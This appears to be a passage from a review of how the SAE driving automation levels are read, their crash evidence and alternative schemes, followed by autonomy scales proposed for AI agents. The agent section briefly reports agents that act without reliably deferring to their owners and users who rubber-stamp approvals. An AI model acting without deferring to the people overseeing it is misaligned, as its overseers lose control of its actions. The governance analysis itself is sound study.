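Liability and regulation also favour Level 2 over Level 3. S&P Global explains that the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 feature is driving, whereas the driver remains responsible at Level 2. The international rules for Level 3 now allow speeds of up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes, but each country has to adopt them in its own law, and few have done so. A manufacturer can introduce a Level 2 system more widely once it is approved under the corresponding Level 2 rules.

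The commercial and technical reasons partly overlap. The sensors are expensive partly because the problem is hard, and a manufacturer that will be liable for crashes has a reason to exclude rain and darkness until it trusts its system in those conditions. Stellantis's reasons included the complexity of validation, cost and limited customer interest. BMW's statements, however, support the explanation that too few people will pay for the product, rather than that it is too hard to build. S&P Global expects cheaper sensors and better computing to make later Level 3 programmes more viable, although it forecasts much faster growth for advanced Level 2 systems through 2030.

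### What crash records show

Some of the best evidence of a safety benefit is for Level 0 features. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, found that cars with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking have about half as many front-to-rear crashes as cars without them.

Partial automation, at Level 2, has a weaker record. In 2024, the IIHS and the affiliated Highway Loss Data Institute published studies of Nissan and BMW models and found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond what crash-avoidance features already did. Such studies compare cars by their equipment, usually without data on whether the driver had switched the feature on. If drivers rarely used it, even a large benefit would be hard to detect. The findings do not show that partial automation is useless or dangerous, but they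 provide no reason to expect a Level 2 car to be safer than a Level 0 car with good emergency braking.

The results for driverless taxis are much more favourable. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers Waymo's driving without a person at the wheel up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates (Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin), Waymo's vehicles had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse, and 92% fewer crashes in which a pedestrian was injured.

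The study is peer-reviewed, but Waymo employees wrote it. The human group includes teenagers, drunk drivers and people in old cars, so the result does not show that a robotaxi is safer than a sober, experienced driver in a new car. But the ordinary mix of drivers is a reasonable comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the service, because those are the drivers already on its streets.

Even 56.7 million miles without a death would be weak evidence that a fleet was less deadly than average. In 2023, American roads had about 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. At that rate, a fleet would average about 0.7 deaths (0.567 × 1.26) over 56.7 million miles. If deaths occurred independently, the chance of having none would be about one in two (e^−0.71 ≈ 0.49).

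### Why crash rates cannot rank the levels

These results are hard to compare across levels because each study has its own vehicles, roads and comparison group. Studies of emergency braking compare cars that have it with similar cars that don't, while the robotaxi studies compare robotaxis with everyone who drives in the same areas. The apparent pattern, with good safety at Level 0, disappointing safety at Level 2 and excellent safety at Level 4, may partly reflect these differences.

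Using the same measure of crashes for every feature would not be enough, because different features drive in different conditions. A feature's overall crash rate is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where w₁ is the share of its distance that it drives in the first kind of condition, r₁ is its crash rate there, and so on. The ODD determines which shares can be above zero. A feature for dry motorways has no distance, and so no crash rate, on wet city streets. If two features have no conditions in common, their overall rates have no term in common either.

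An invented example shows how misleading a direct comparison can be.

| | Level 2 feature on motorways | Level 4 feature on city streets |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million km with the feature | 1 | 2 |
| Crashes per million km for human drivers on the same roads | 1 | 4 |
| Feature's rate as a share of the human rate | 100% | 50% |

The Level 2 feature has the lower crash rate only because motorways have fewer crashes. Compared with human drivers on the same roads, it makes no difference to safety, while the Level 4 feature halves the crash rate in the city. This comparison is much better than comparing the two features' crash rates directly, but it still does not isolate the effect of the level, because the data don't show how the Level 4 feature would perform on a motorway.

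A crash rate also measures the system alone at Level 4, but the driver and system together at Level 2. An attentive driver can make a poor Level 2 system look safe by correcting its mistakes. The system can look even safer if the driver takes over a second before a collision and the researchers count that crash as manual driving.

A fair test of the levels would compare features at different levels on the same roads, at the same speeds and in the same weather, with similar cars and users. Data from a carmaker that sold both a Level 2 and a Level 3 feature for the same motorway traffic could come close, though the withdrawal of Level 3 features will make such data scarce. With only one such pair, the better feature might just have better software. Researchers would need to find the same difference in pairs from several manufacturers before attributing it to the level.

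## How do people read the numbers, and what could replace them?

SAE International wrote its levels for engineers, but car buyers, journalists and salespeople use them too. The definitions can't show what these people think a level means, so researchers have to ask them.

### Testing the names

*Consumer Confusion with Levels of Vehicle Automation*, by Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, reports a 2018 online survey that compared the SAE names and definitions with simpler ones. For each of six types of automation, shown in random order, participants read a name and a definition, then ticked which of four tasks they would still perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, and responding in an emergency. They earned a point for each box they correctly ticked or left blank, so scores ran from 0 to 4. The average was 2.77, compared with an expected 2 for someone who tossed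 a coin for each box.

Of the 292 people who completed the survey, 111 saw the SAE wording and 181 saw one of three sets of alternative names. Seppelt and colleagues compared each SAE name's score with the score for the best alternative.

| SAE name | Best alternative | Which did people understand better? |
|---|---|---|
| No driving automation (0) | Intervention technology | SAE name |
| Driver assistance (1) | Assisted driving | Alternative |
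| Partial driving automation (2) | Supervised driving | No significant difference |
| Conditional driving automation (3) | Self-driving test vehicle | Alternative |
| High driving automation (4) | Conditional self-driving | SAE name |
| Full driving automation (5) | Driverless | No significant difference |

This is a weak result for the alternatives, because choosing the best of several names already gave them an advantage. The Level 3 result is also hard to use, because a "self-driving test vehicle" is a prototype with a professional supervisor, whereas the user of a Level 3 feature may stop watching the road.

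"Conditional self-driving" had the lowest score of the six alternatives, 1.62, which is worse than chance. Its definition limited the technology to certain conditions, such as highways. Some participants may have understood this and ticked the tasks they would perform on the rest of the trip. If so, the low score reflects confusion about the question more than about the feature.

Small differences in the scores may not mean much, because two groups that saw the same name, "driver assistance", with the same definition averaged 3.23 and 3.60. The participants were unusually old, with a mean age of about 62, and the researchers recruited them through university websites.

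The score also gives every mistake the same weight. A driver who wrongly expects to keep steering loses one point, the same as one who wrongly stops watching the road, although the second mistake is much more dangerous. Two names with the same average score could therefore differ in how safely people would act on them.

Participants understood the extremes best, so Seppelt and colleagues suggested telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding", but did not test these two words.

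Product names also affect what drivers think is safe. *What's in a name?* (2020) describes a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems. Each driver heard two of the names and judged which activities besides driving would be safe while the system was on. Drivers were most likely to consider these activities safe when the name was "Autopilot". All five systems were Level 2, so the level could not explain the difference.

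### Surveys about "self-driving" cars

In a 2021 study by Harms and colleagues, 92% of European consumers thought many brands were already selling self-driving cars, according to Kim and colleagues. No car with a Level 3 feature had yet reached the European market. The study covered four countries, so the figure does not describe Europe as a whole. Kim and colleagues, who include Harms, give neither the sample size nor the wording of the question.

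Other polls found smaller majorities. According to What Car?'s *More than half of drivers think they can buy a self-driving car*, 52% of 2,000 British drivers and 72% of 2,000 American drivers believed they could buy a fully autonomous car. eDriving's *Drivers are confused about the capabilities of their vehicles* reports a figure above 70% for drivers in several parts of the world. The polls differ in country, date and question, so the gap between 52% and 92% doesn't show that confusion is rising or falling.

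J.D. Power (2021) asked people to choose one of seven definitions of a "fully automated self-driving vehicle". Only 37% chose either of the two that the survey counted as correct, which were based on Levels 4 and 5. Another 55% chose descriptions of driver assistance. MIT CTL's *Fully Automated, Self-Driving Vehicles* reports a similar result a year later, when 65% chose a wrong definition.

Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the 2021 results essentially meaningless. In his opinion article for Streetsblog USA, he points out that J3016 rejects the term "self-driving" and advises against calling a Level 4 feature "fully automated". One of the two "correct" answers was therefore wrong by the standard's own rules. But this objection affects only the 37%. The 55% still misunderstood something important, because "fully automated" does not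 mean driver assistance under any definition.

These surveys are good evidence that many people overestimate what cars can do. But they asked about words such as "self-driving", so we can't infer much from them about how people read the SAE numbers. Seppelt and colleagues likewise tested names and definitions without the numerals.

To study how people use the levels, Kim and colleagues held a three-hour workshop at a 2023 conference with seven experts from universities, public bodies, research organisations and the car industry. The experts split into groups representing drivers, manufacturers and policymakers, so the "driver" view came from experts imagining what drivers need, not from ordinary drivers. The workshop and the examples Kim and colleagues collected from manuals and advertising can show ways people might use or misread the levels, but not how many people do so.

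Kim and colleagues conclude that people treat the SAE levels as an ordinal scale even though the standard calls them nominal. This conclusion combines the belief that a higher level does more of the driving, which is right, with the belief that it is safer or better value, which goes beyond the criteria. A better study would separate the two. It could give people the same description of a feature, labelled "Level 2", "Level 4" or "Type B" at random, and ask them how safe the feature is. If the ratings rose with the number, people would be wrongly inferring safety from the number itself.

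### Level 2+ and Level 2++

Some manufacturers and suppliers advertise "Level 2+" systems, which often let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Companies tend to use "Level 2++" for systems that also assist on city streets, but neither term has an agreed meaning. Kim and colleagues note that the plus sign makes a system seem close to Level 3. But the driver still has to watch the road, as with any Level 2 system.

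Koopman's blog post *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) explains the appeal of the label. Once a car can stay in its lane and keep its distance from other vehicles, competition pushes companies to add lane changes, merging and traffic light detection. None of these features raises the level, so companies need another label to advertise them. The plus sign suggests progress, while the driver remains responsible for crashes and the company avoids the rules for Levels 3 to 5.

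Barbara Wendling, the chair of the J3016 committee, rejected the term in her interview with SAE International. She argued that the person in the driver's seat either has to supervise or does not. A company can't claim that its system performs the whole driving task, "except sometimes it screws up", because a system that needs a driver to pay attention for that reason is Level 2.

Wendling accepted that marketing departments manipulate names, but thought that engineers know the difference. She expected the threat of lawsuits and complaints from competitors to deter companies from passing off a Level 2 feature as Level 3. This threat is less of a deterrent to using "Level 2+", because a company can use that label while truthfully telling drivers that they must pay attention.

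Koopman knows that J3016 forbids the term "Level 2+" but wants SAE International or legislators to define it, since the industry will use it anyway. He would call a feature Level 2+ if it meets the requirements for Level 2 and can also move from one road to another at an intersection or interchange. A system that can change lanes on a motorway would be Level 2, and it would be Level 2+ if it could also take an exit or turn left at a crossroads.

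Koopman wants regulators to treat Level 2+ like Level 3 because he doubts that ordinary people can supervise such systems for long. A driver who turns left manually can wait until the road is clear, but a driver who is supervising has to notice that the car is about to turn in front of an oncoming vehicle and brake in time. If the car has made the same turn correctly a hundred times, the driver may not be ready when it makes a mistake. He thinks the car should have to keep everyone safe until the driver is ready to take over, which might take 10 or 30 seconds.

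In his proposal, a Level 2+ feature has the same role as any other Level 2 feature and differs only in the manoeuvres it can make, so the plus sign does not mark a point between Levels 2 and 3. "Level 2 with turns" would be more accurate and would not suggest that the driver has less to do.

Koopman's definition would also change which systems may use the label. A hands-free motorway system that cannot take exits would lose its plus sign, while a system that turns at intersections would gain one even if the driver had to keep both hands on the wheel.

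The evidence for drawing the line at turns is thin. Koopman argues from crashes, general research on complacency and a conceptual graph in which safety falls as drivers come to trust a system. None of this shows that turning is the point at which supervision fails. A driver may well be more attentive in a city with frequent turns than on an empty motorway. Koopman acknowledges that other criteria are possible, and defends his as simple and relatively unambiguous. This defence is reasonable because a regulator needs a line that companies cannot easily dispute.

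Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, argues in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* that international rules should prohibit both functions at Level 2 until scientists agree that they are safe. His rule would ban motorway systems that Koopman would leave in Level 2.

Koopman took a stricter position in 2022, when he called any vehicle that turns at intersections without driver input a prototype that only trained test drivers should operate. His 2024 proposal accepts that customers already use such vehicles and asks for tighter rules. The issue has become more urgent in Europe, where the Netherlands was the first country to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), according to IO+'s *61 percent are not yet ready to use a self-driving car* (2026). Koopman calls this system the "poster child" for Level 2+.

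### The argument against numbering

Stayton and Stilgoe, the social researchers who object to calling supervised prototypes Level 4, also object to numbering the levels. In Technology and Society, they argue that the numbers imply that automation increases in equal steps, that each step replaces more human work, and that the highest level is the natural goal. They do not think a clause calling the levels nominal can overcome people's intuitions about numbers.

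They think this affects what engineers build as well as what the public believes. If progress means reaching Level 5, companies will invest in sensors, data and computing power, and may neglect detailed maps, communication between vehicles, and changes to the road, although these could be just as useful. A city might gain more from a slow shuttle on a simple route than from a car that can drive almost anywhere, but switching from the car to the shuttle looks like moving down the scale.

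Stayton and Stilgoe recommend that developers describe the conditions a system needs instead of using numbered levels. The description would cover the roads, the infrastructure, the behaviour of other road users, and how people and machines share the work. It would be much more informative than a level but harder to summarise. The formal descriptions of operational design domains (ODDs) discussed earlier already cover part of it.

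Stayton and Stilgoe's own example of railways suggests that numbers are not always harmful. Passenger trains have four numbered Grades of Automation, and they say levels have been more successful in constrained environments like this. London's Victoria line has run automatically since 1968, and the Docklands Light Railway has had no onboard drivers since 1987. On a closed track, everyone knows roughly which conditions a train has to handle. When two systems have the same domain, the containment rule for usage specifications ranks them by level alone, so a number can convey most of what matters. On public roads, two features at the same level may have completely different domains.

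The objection to levels is older than the SAE scheme. In a 2012 report on military autonomy, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, listed three ways people misinterpret levels. They assume that autonomy means handing a complete task to a computer, that a vehicle always operates at one level, and that the levels are discrete "scaffolds of increasing difficulty". The Board recommended that the department stop debating levels and describe how people and machines divide functions in each phase of a mission.

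SAE International has addressed most of these misreadings. It divides driving into separate tasks, assigns levels to features rather than whole vehicles, and denies that the numbers rank technical sophistication, though it does insist that the levels are discrete. But clarifying a standard does little for readers who know only its numbers. Stayton and Stilgoe found that people in the industry still often call a whole vehicle "Level 4", and that people still treat the levels as steps of increasing difficulty.

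Wendling answered such criticism by defending J3016 as a comprehensive and coherent convention. She added that critics "couldn't even be having these arguments" without its framework and language. This is partly true, since Stayton and Stilgoe use the terms "Level 3" and "Level 4" to explain what is wrong with describing test cars as Level 4, and they credit SAE International with providing a much-needed language.

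Her argument supports having a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't show that the vocabulary needs numbers. The German project group of 2010 distinguished most of the same categories by name alone. The better argument for keeping the numbers now is that changing them would be disruptive, since laws, contracts and research already use them.

Wendling also said that J3016 is not really aimed at the public, who can use SAE International's simplified chart instead. Koopman thinks that anything meant for the public has to be clear from a single picture. The chart fails that test because it leaves out OEDR, the work of watching and responding, which Wendling admitted her committee had found no correct way to draw. OEDR separates Level 2 from Level 3, so drivers need it to know whether they have to watch the road.

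### Modes instead of levels

Most of the proposed replacements start from what the person in the car has to do. Shi's *User-Centered Communication of Automated Driving to Promote Road Safety* describes the three modes that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) uses.

- In assisted driving, the person is the driver.
- In automated driving, the person is a fallback-ready user.
- In autonomous driving, the person is a passenger.

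The modes correspond to Levels 1 and 2, Level 3, and Levels 4 and 5. They therefore form an unnumbered ordinal scale of the person's responsibility for driving. The scheme is meant for communication with the public, so Shi recommends J3016 for expert discussion.

Each mode comes with instructions. Drivers who use assistance need to know that supervising the system is an extra task, on top of watching the road. A user who gets a takeover request should look at the traffic before switching the system off. There is no need to rush, because the international rules for Level 3 allow at least 10 seconds. Neither a level number nor the word "automated" includes this advice. The benefit would come from the explanation, which a manufacturer could attach to "Level 3" just as well.

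Shi also argues for telling people what to do instead of publicising what others do wrong. She relies on research on social norms, which found that people are more likely to do something if they believe it is common. A headline about how many drivers treat assisted cars as self-driving might therefore encourage the behaviour. This is plausible, but Shi cites studies of other behaviour, such as using a phone while driving, and does not report an experiment with driving automation.

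Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, uses the same three modes. Kim and colleagues trace them to a 2019 paper by Schram, which replaced "levels of automation" with "driving modes". Euro NCAP also assesses the assistance systems in particular cars. A buyer can thus learn the driver's role from the mode and the quality of the system from the assessment. People often try to read both from a single SAE number.

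Koopman's 2021 scheme has five modes. It separates driving from responsibility for safety and includes safety tasks other than driving, such as making sure that children wear seat belts.

| Koopman's mode | Who drives? | Who is responsible for driving safety? | Who is responsible for other safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Person, with help | Person | Person |
| Supervised | Vehicle | Person | Person |
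| Automated | Vehicle | Vehicle | Person |
| Autonomous | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| Road testing | Vehicle | Trained safety driver | Person |

The four modes from "assistive" to "autonomous" pass Guttman's test for nested answers, because the vehicle takes over one more column in each row. They therefore form an ordinal scale. "Road testing" has the same division of work as "supervised" and differs only in the training of the person, so it has no separate place in the order. It is a useful category for prototypes because a city can tell from it that an expert has to watch the car, whatever level the developer hopes to reach.

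Koopman's modes and the German ones from BASt use the same words differently. BASt uses "automated" for Level 3, while Koopman uses it for Levels 4 and 5. He places Level 3 under "supervised" because the standard requires a Level 3 user to react to some failures without an alert. This placement is questionable, since he tells people in supervised mode to keep their eyes on the road, which the standard does not require at Level 3. If both schemes came into use, a driver who had learned that "automated" means no takeover requests might miss one in a car that uses the German terms.

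Mobileye, a company that supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, proposed a simpler scheme in 2023. It classifies systems by whether drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and whether they must keep their eyes on the road. These criteria allow four combinations, but keeping one's hands on the wheel while looking away makes little sense. The remaining three are "eyes-on, hands-on", "eyes-on, hands-off" and "eyes-off, hands-off". Mobileye added "no driver" as a fourth category.

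These categories also form an ordinal scale, with less for the driver to do at each step. They separate ordinary Level 2 systems from the hands-free ones that companies often call Level 2+, and drivers can follow their names as instructions. But drivers can't tell from "eyes-off" whether they may fall asleep, which is the difference between Level 3 and Level 4. "Hands-off" could also encourage drivers to relax when their main duty is still to watch the road. The scheme also suits Mobileye commercially, because the company sells separate products for its categories.

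Two other proposals use different boundaries. MEDIATOR, a European research project, grouped Levels 3 and 4 in a single mode, which removes the distinction between users who must stay awake and users who need not. The industry commentator Alex Roy proposed separating "human-assisted" systems from "geotonomous" ones, which drive themselves but only in certain areas. "Geotonomous" is an unfamiliar word, but it is the only name among these proposals that refers to the limits of the domain.

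### A legal test

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a two-part "self-driving test" instead of the SAE levels. The manufacturer must have designed or adapted the vehicle intending a feature to let it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be capable of doing so safely and legally.

Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 system doesn't meet this test, no matter how many turns it can make, because its driver has to monitor it. The legal line is therefore close to SAE International's line between Levels 2 and 3.

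The capability requirement is a major difference from J3016. Under the Act, design intent is necessary but not sufficient, so poor performance can show that a vehicle fails the test. The government must set safety principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

A vehicle that passes needs authorisation before anyone may use it as a self-driving vehicle. The authorisation distinguishes features that need a "user-in-charge" from those that do not. A user-in-charge is a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it while the feature is on. They are generally not liable for offences arising from the vehicle's driving, but have to take over if the vehicle issues a proper request. A licensed operator has to oversee the vehicle on journeys without a user-in-charge.

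The Act's user-in-charge category is broader than SAE International's fallback-ready user. It can include someone in the driver's seat of a car with a Level 4 motorway feature who will have to drive after the exit. User-in-charge is a legal position under the Act, whereas J3016's category depends on whether the system is designed to rely on the person for fallback.

The self-driving test has two outcomes, pass and fail. They are ordered in one respect, since only a vehicle that passes has shown the required capability. But the test does not rank the vehicles that pass or recognise a partial pass. The Act also allows the government to restrict terms such as "self-driving" in marketing to authorised vehicles, which is a more direct response to the confusion found in the surveys than a new set of levels would be.

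### Is any replacement clearly better?

The schemes divide up the SAE levels in different places.

| SAE level | BASt and Euro NCAP | Koopman | Mobileye | UK Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assisted | Assistive | Eyes-on, hands-on | Not self-driving |
| 2 | Assisted | Assistive or supervised | Eyes-on, hands-on or hands-off | Not self-driving |
| 3 | Automated | Supervised | Eyes-off, hands-off | Self-driving with a user-in-charge, if safe and legal |
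| 4 and 5 | Autonomous | Automated or autonomous | Eyes-off, hands-off or no driver | Self-driving with or without a user-in-charge, if safe and legal |

The best column depends on the reader's purpose. A driver who wants to know whether to watch the road can use the BASt modes. A regulator who worries about hands-free driving needs Mobileye's distinction within Level 2, which the BASt modes lack. Someone planning a taxi service without staff on board needs to know who will help passengers after a crash, and only Koopman's modes assign that task. An engineer needs the ODD, which none of these categories specifies.

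Kim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their review and workshop. They want to replace the single scale from 0 to 5 with separate descriptions of the system, its domain and the person's responsibilities. They also warn that proposing a clearly better taxonomy is "far from straightforward", partly because any classification has to leave something out.

As a compromise, they suggest a detailed layer for experts and a simpler one for the public. They compare this to biology, where everyone uses the same classification, but most people need only the genus of small cats, *Felis*, while specialists need the species.

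This works only if every expert category belongs to exactly one public category, as every species belongs to one genus. The BASt modes meet this condition, because someone who knows a feature's SAE level can always look up its mode. Koopman's modes do not, since a Level 2 feature may be assistive or supervised. If they were the public layer, experts would have to record more than the SAE level, such as who controls the steering and speed in practice.

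For the public layer, Kim and colleagues suggest "manual driving", "assisted driving", "supervised automation" and "unsupervised automation". They hope names will discourage people from ranking the categories, but these names have an obvious order, and anyone who believes more automation is better can still rank them. The names' advantage over a number such as "2" is that the word "supervised" reminds people to supervise.

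Fewer categories may also match how people already think. MIT CTL found that consumers preferred the same three terms, "assisted driving", "driver assistance" and "semi-autonomous", for several different levels. The designers of a driver survey for L3Pilot, a European project that tested automated cars, said that even experts find it challenging to tell SAE Level 3 from Level 4. But merging those levels would hide whether a user may sleep, so the merged category could be more dangerous even if it is easier to remember.

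Seppelt and colleagues' survey comes closest to a direct comparison, and it found no clear winner. It did not include the full BASt, Koopman or Mobileye schemes, but it tested "autonomous driving", BASt's name for its highest mode, as one of three names for a vehicle that drives itself for the entire trip. With the same definition, "driverless" scored 3.06 and "autonomous driving" 2.43. Different groups saw the two names, and groups could differ noticeably even when they saw identical wording, so the lower score is only a reason to test the name again.

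A fair comparison of whole schemes would give each group of drivers one scheme and then ask everyone the same practical questions, such as whether they may watch a film or sleep, and what to do if the car requests help. Asking drivers to match features to categories instead would favour schemes with few categories, because a guess is right half the time with two categories but only a sixth of the time with six. Researchers should also count dangerous mistakes separately, because a scheme that leads some drivers to watch the road unnecessarily is safer than one that leads the same number to look away when they should be watching.

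## What do the autonomy levels proposed for AI agents rank?

Carmakers and regulators argue about one established set of levels, but people who build or govern AI agents can choose from at least a dozen scales, most of them published since 2025. The same agent can be Level 3 on one scale and Level 4 on another. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes recent agent scales as "ordinal", a word that SAE International rejects for its own levels. On an ordinal scale, a higher number has to mean more of some property, and the agent scales differ in which property they rank.

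*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of agent evaluation, distinguishes scales based on the tasks an agent can perform, the agent's role, or the user's role. Other scales rank how much of a program an AI model controls, or how closely a person must authorise an agent's actions.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes the most detailed scale based on the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. The user is the person or other AI agent that makes the initial request.

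The example for every level is an agent with the same model, tools and computer, whose user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

- At L1, the user plans the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code.
- At L2, the agent drafts a plan, which the user edits, and they divide the work. The user can take over the agent's part at any time.
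- At L3, the agent does most of the planning and the work, and asks which literature to explore further. The user can comment and request changes, but may be unable to take over directly.
- At L4, the agent displays its plan without asking for feedback. It contacts the user only about matters such as a login it lacks or the format of the final report.
- At L5, the agent turns the request into a finished report by itself.

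| Level | User's role | Controls the agent must have | Examples, as of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user manages the planning and invokes or approves each action | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2 | Collaborator | Either side can hand over control, and both can see progress | OpenAI Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | The user can give detailed feedback, beyond simple approval | Gemini Deep Research, GitHub Copilot Agent |
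| L4 | Approver | The agent requests approval for consequential actions, and the user can set the conditions | Devin, Manus |
| L5 | Observer | The user has an emergency off switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and environment. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can have high autonomy on a simple task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has low agency and high autonomy.

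So the number doesn't measure how much an agent can do or how much damage it can cause. Feng and colleagues add that more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent. SAE International similarly denies that its levels rank merit, but Feng and colleagues don't conclude that their own levels have no order, and they describe them as "escalating".

The levels are clearly ordered by how much the agent asks of its user, which falls at each level. The user's power to intervene also falls, from taking over at any time at L2 to only switching the agent off at L5. But the two need not fall together. A developer could build an agent that never asks for anything but lets its user take over at any moment. Such an agent would be L5 by how much it asks of its user, but its user would have the control expected at L2. The framework has no row for this agent, just as the SAE table has no row for some features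 that engineers could build.

### Certificates for agents

Feng and colleagues propose using the levels in "autonomy certificates". A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications (such as its model, prompts and tools) and its environment. The certificate would thus add an environment to the level, much as a usage specification adds a domain to an SAE level.

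To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent operates at the claimed level and no higher. A government institute, nonprofit or company would then test the agent privately and issue the certificate or ask for changes. The developer would have to renew it after giving the agent a new tool or moving it to a new environment.

Certificates could help developers combine agents from different companies. A group of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of only L5 agents might communicate so little that it would be hard to steer or audit.

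A certificate would be a weaker guarantee of safety. Feng and colleagues judge that an L5 agent that can earn money on its own poses similar risks to an L4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. They use this example to criticise company safety frameworks that set thresholds by what an agent can do unaided. But the example also shows that a cap at L4 achieves little if the user approves everything, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem at that level.

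*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the levels to sort a company's agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses them to describe how a person and an agent share control, and adds five levels of agency, each of which typically includes the capabilities of those below. Reversibility is part of agency, so an agent's autonomy level determines whether a person must approve the deletion of a database, but not whether anyone can restore it.

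### Scales that rise with ability

An older scheme links autonomy more closely to ability. In "Levels of AGI" (2023), Morris and colleagues grade progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of mental tasks. Their performance levels run from "emerging", roughly equal to an unskilled person, to "superhuman". A separate table gives five levels of autonomy, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce:

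1. As a tool, the AI automates mundane parts of a task that a person controls.
2. As a consultant, it has a substantial role, but only when someone calls on it.
3. As a collaborator, it is the person's equal.
4. As an expert, it leads, and the person gives guidance or does subtasks.
5. As an agent, it is fully autonomous.

The names of these levels are easy to confuse with other uses of the same words. For Morris and colleagues, the "consultant" is the AI at Level 2, but for Feng and colleagues it is the user at L3. "Expert" is both the third level of performance and the fourth level of autonomy in Morris and colleagues' scheme. Most systems that people now call agents would not qualify as an "agent" in that scheme, because they are not fully autonomous.

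Morris and colleagues also give example risks for the levels, from over-reliance on writing tools at Level 1 to mass displacement of workers at Level 4. These risks differ in kind, and the level numbers do not rank them by severity.

According to Lassiter and Bent, Morris and colleagues suggest that systems reach higher levels of autonomy as their capabilities progress. Feng and colleagues object that strong capabilities are useful at every level. Both can be right, since capability may limit how much autonomy is sensible while the developer chooses a level below that limit. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) turns this into a procedure in which organisations first rate an agent on five levels of capability, then decide how much autonomy to allow, using the rating as one input.

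*Agents of Chaos* describes a 2025 scale by Mirsky that runs from L0 to L5. An L2 agent can carry out well-defined subtasks, while an L3 agent also notices when a situation exceeds its competence and hands control to a person. The agents in the study sent emails, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but the paper places them at L2 because they could not reliably tell when to defer to their owner.

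An agent that does all this without consulting anyone would be near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. Its poor judgement lowers its level on Mirsky's scale but can raise its level on Feng and colleagues' scale, because it asks for less help. A regulator who applied lighter rules to lower levels on Mirsky's scale would therefore be lenient with an agent because of the weakness that makes it dangerous.

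*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines its levels, AAI-0 to AAI-4, by numerical thresholds instead of roles. AAI-2, for example, requires a measured rate of self-improvement above zero for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. Tests can therefore show that a system does not meet a claimed level, though someone still has to choose the thresholds.

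### Who controls the program?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much of a program's flow the AI model determines.

| Level, from lowest to highest | What the model determines |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course; it only produces output |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program takes |
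| Tool call | Which function the program runs, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Whether the program continues, and with which step |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs |

A person could assign most of these levels by reading the software, but its structure does not show how much the user supervises it. For example, an agent that writes and runs new code is at the top level whether or not it asks for permission before each run.

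The levels are mostly cumulative. A model that chooses a function has also chosen a path, at least in the sample code that Mitchell and colleagues give. However, they describe a router as controlling *when* the program does something and a tool call as controlling *how*. One program might let the model choose when to send a fixed reminder, and another might let it write the reminder but send it every Monday. Each model controls something the other doesn't, so by this description the two programs are as hard to rank as lane centring and adaptive cruise control.

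Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk to people increases as users cede control, and that nobody should develop agents at the highest level. But they also find that some benefits grow with the level. For example, an agent that needs less guidance can help its user with more things, although it may also replace workers. The levels therefore rank how much control users cede, and the claim that risk rises with them needs separate evidence.

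### Levels adapted from driving

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE levels directly, replacing the driver with a "principal", the person or group directing the agent. The levels run from A.0, where the system can act only as the principal dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight.

The middle of this scale is harder to order than the ends. An A.3 agent can do the majority of tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. An A.4 agent can do all tasks, but only in certain circumstances. If one agent handles most of a company's correspondence in every country and another handles all of it in Norway alone, the second has the higher level, although the first does much that the second can't. As in the SAE levels, a single number combines what the system does with where it does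 it. Whether an agent does "the majority of tasks" also depends on how the tasks are counted.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe agents by "agentic profiles" rather than by autonomy alone. Each profile combines scales for autonomy, efficacy (how much an agent can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. They draw up profiles for AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 with tools, and Waymo. Like usage specifications, these profiles form only a partial order, because one agent can be higher than another on one scale and lower on a different one.

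The efficacy scale uses a single number for both the size of an agent's impact and the kind of environment it acts in, which can hide differences between agents. The environment can be simulated, "mediated" (the agent affects the world only through people) or physical.

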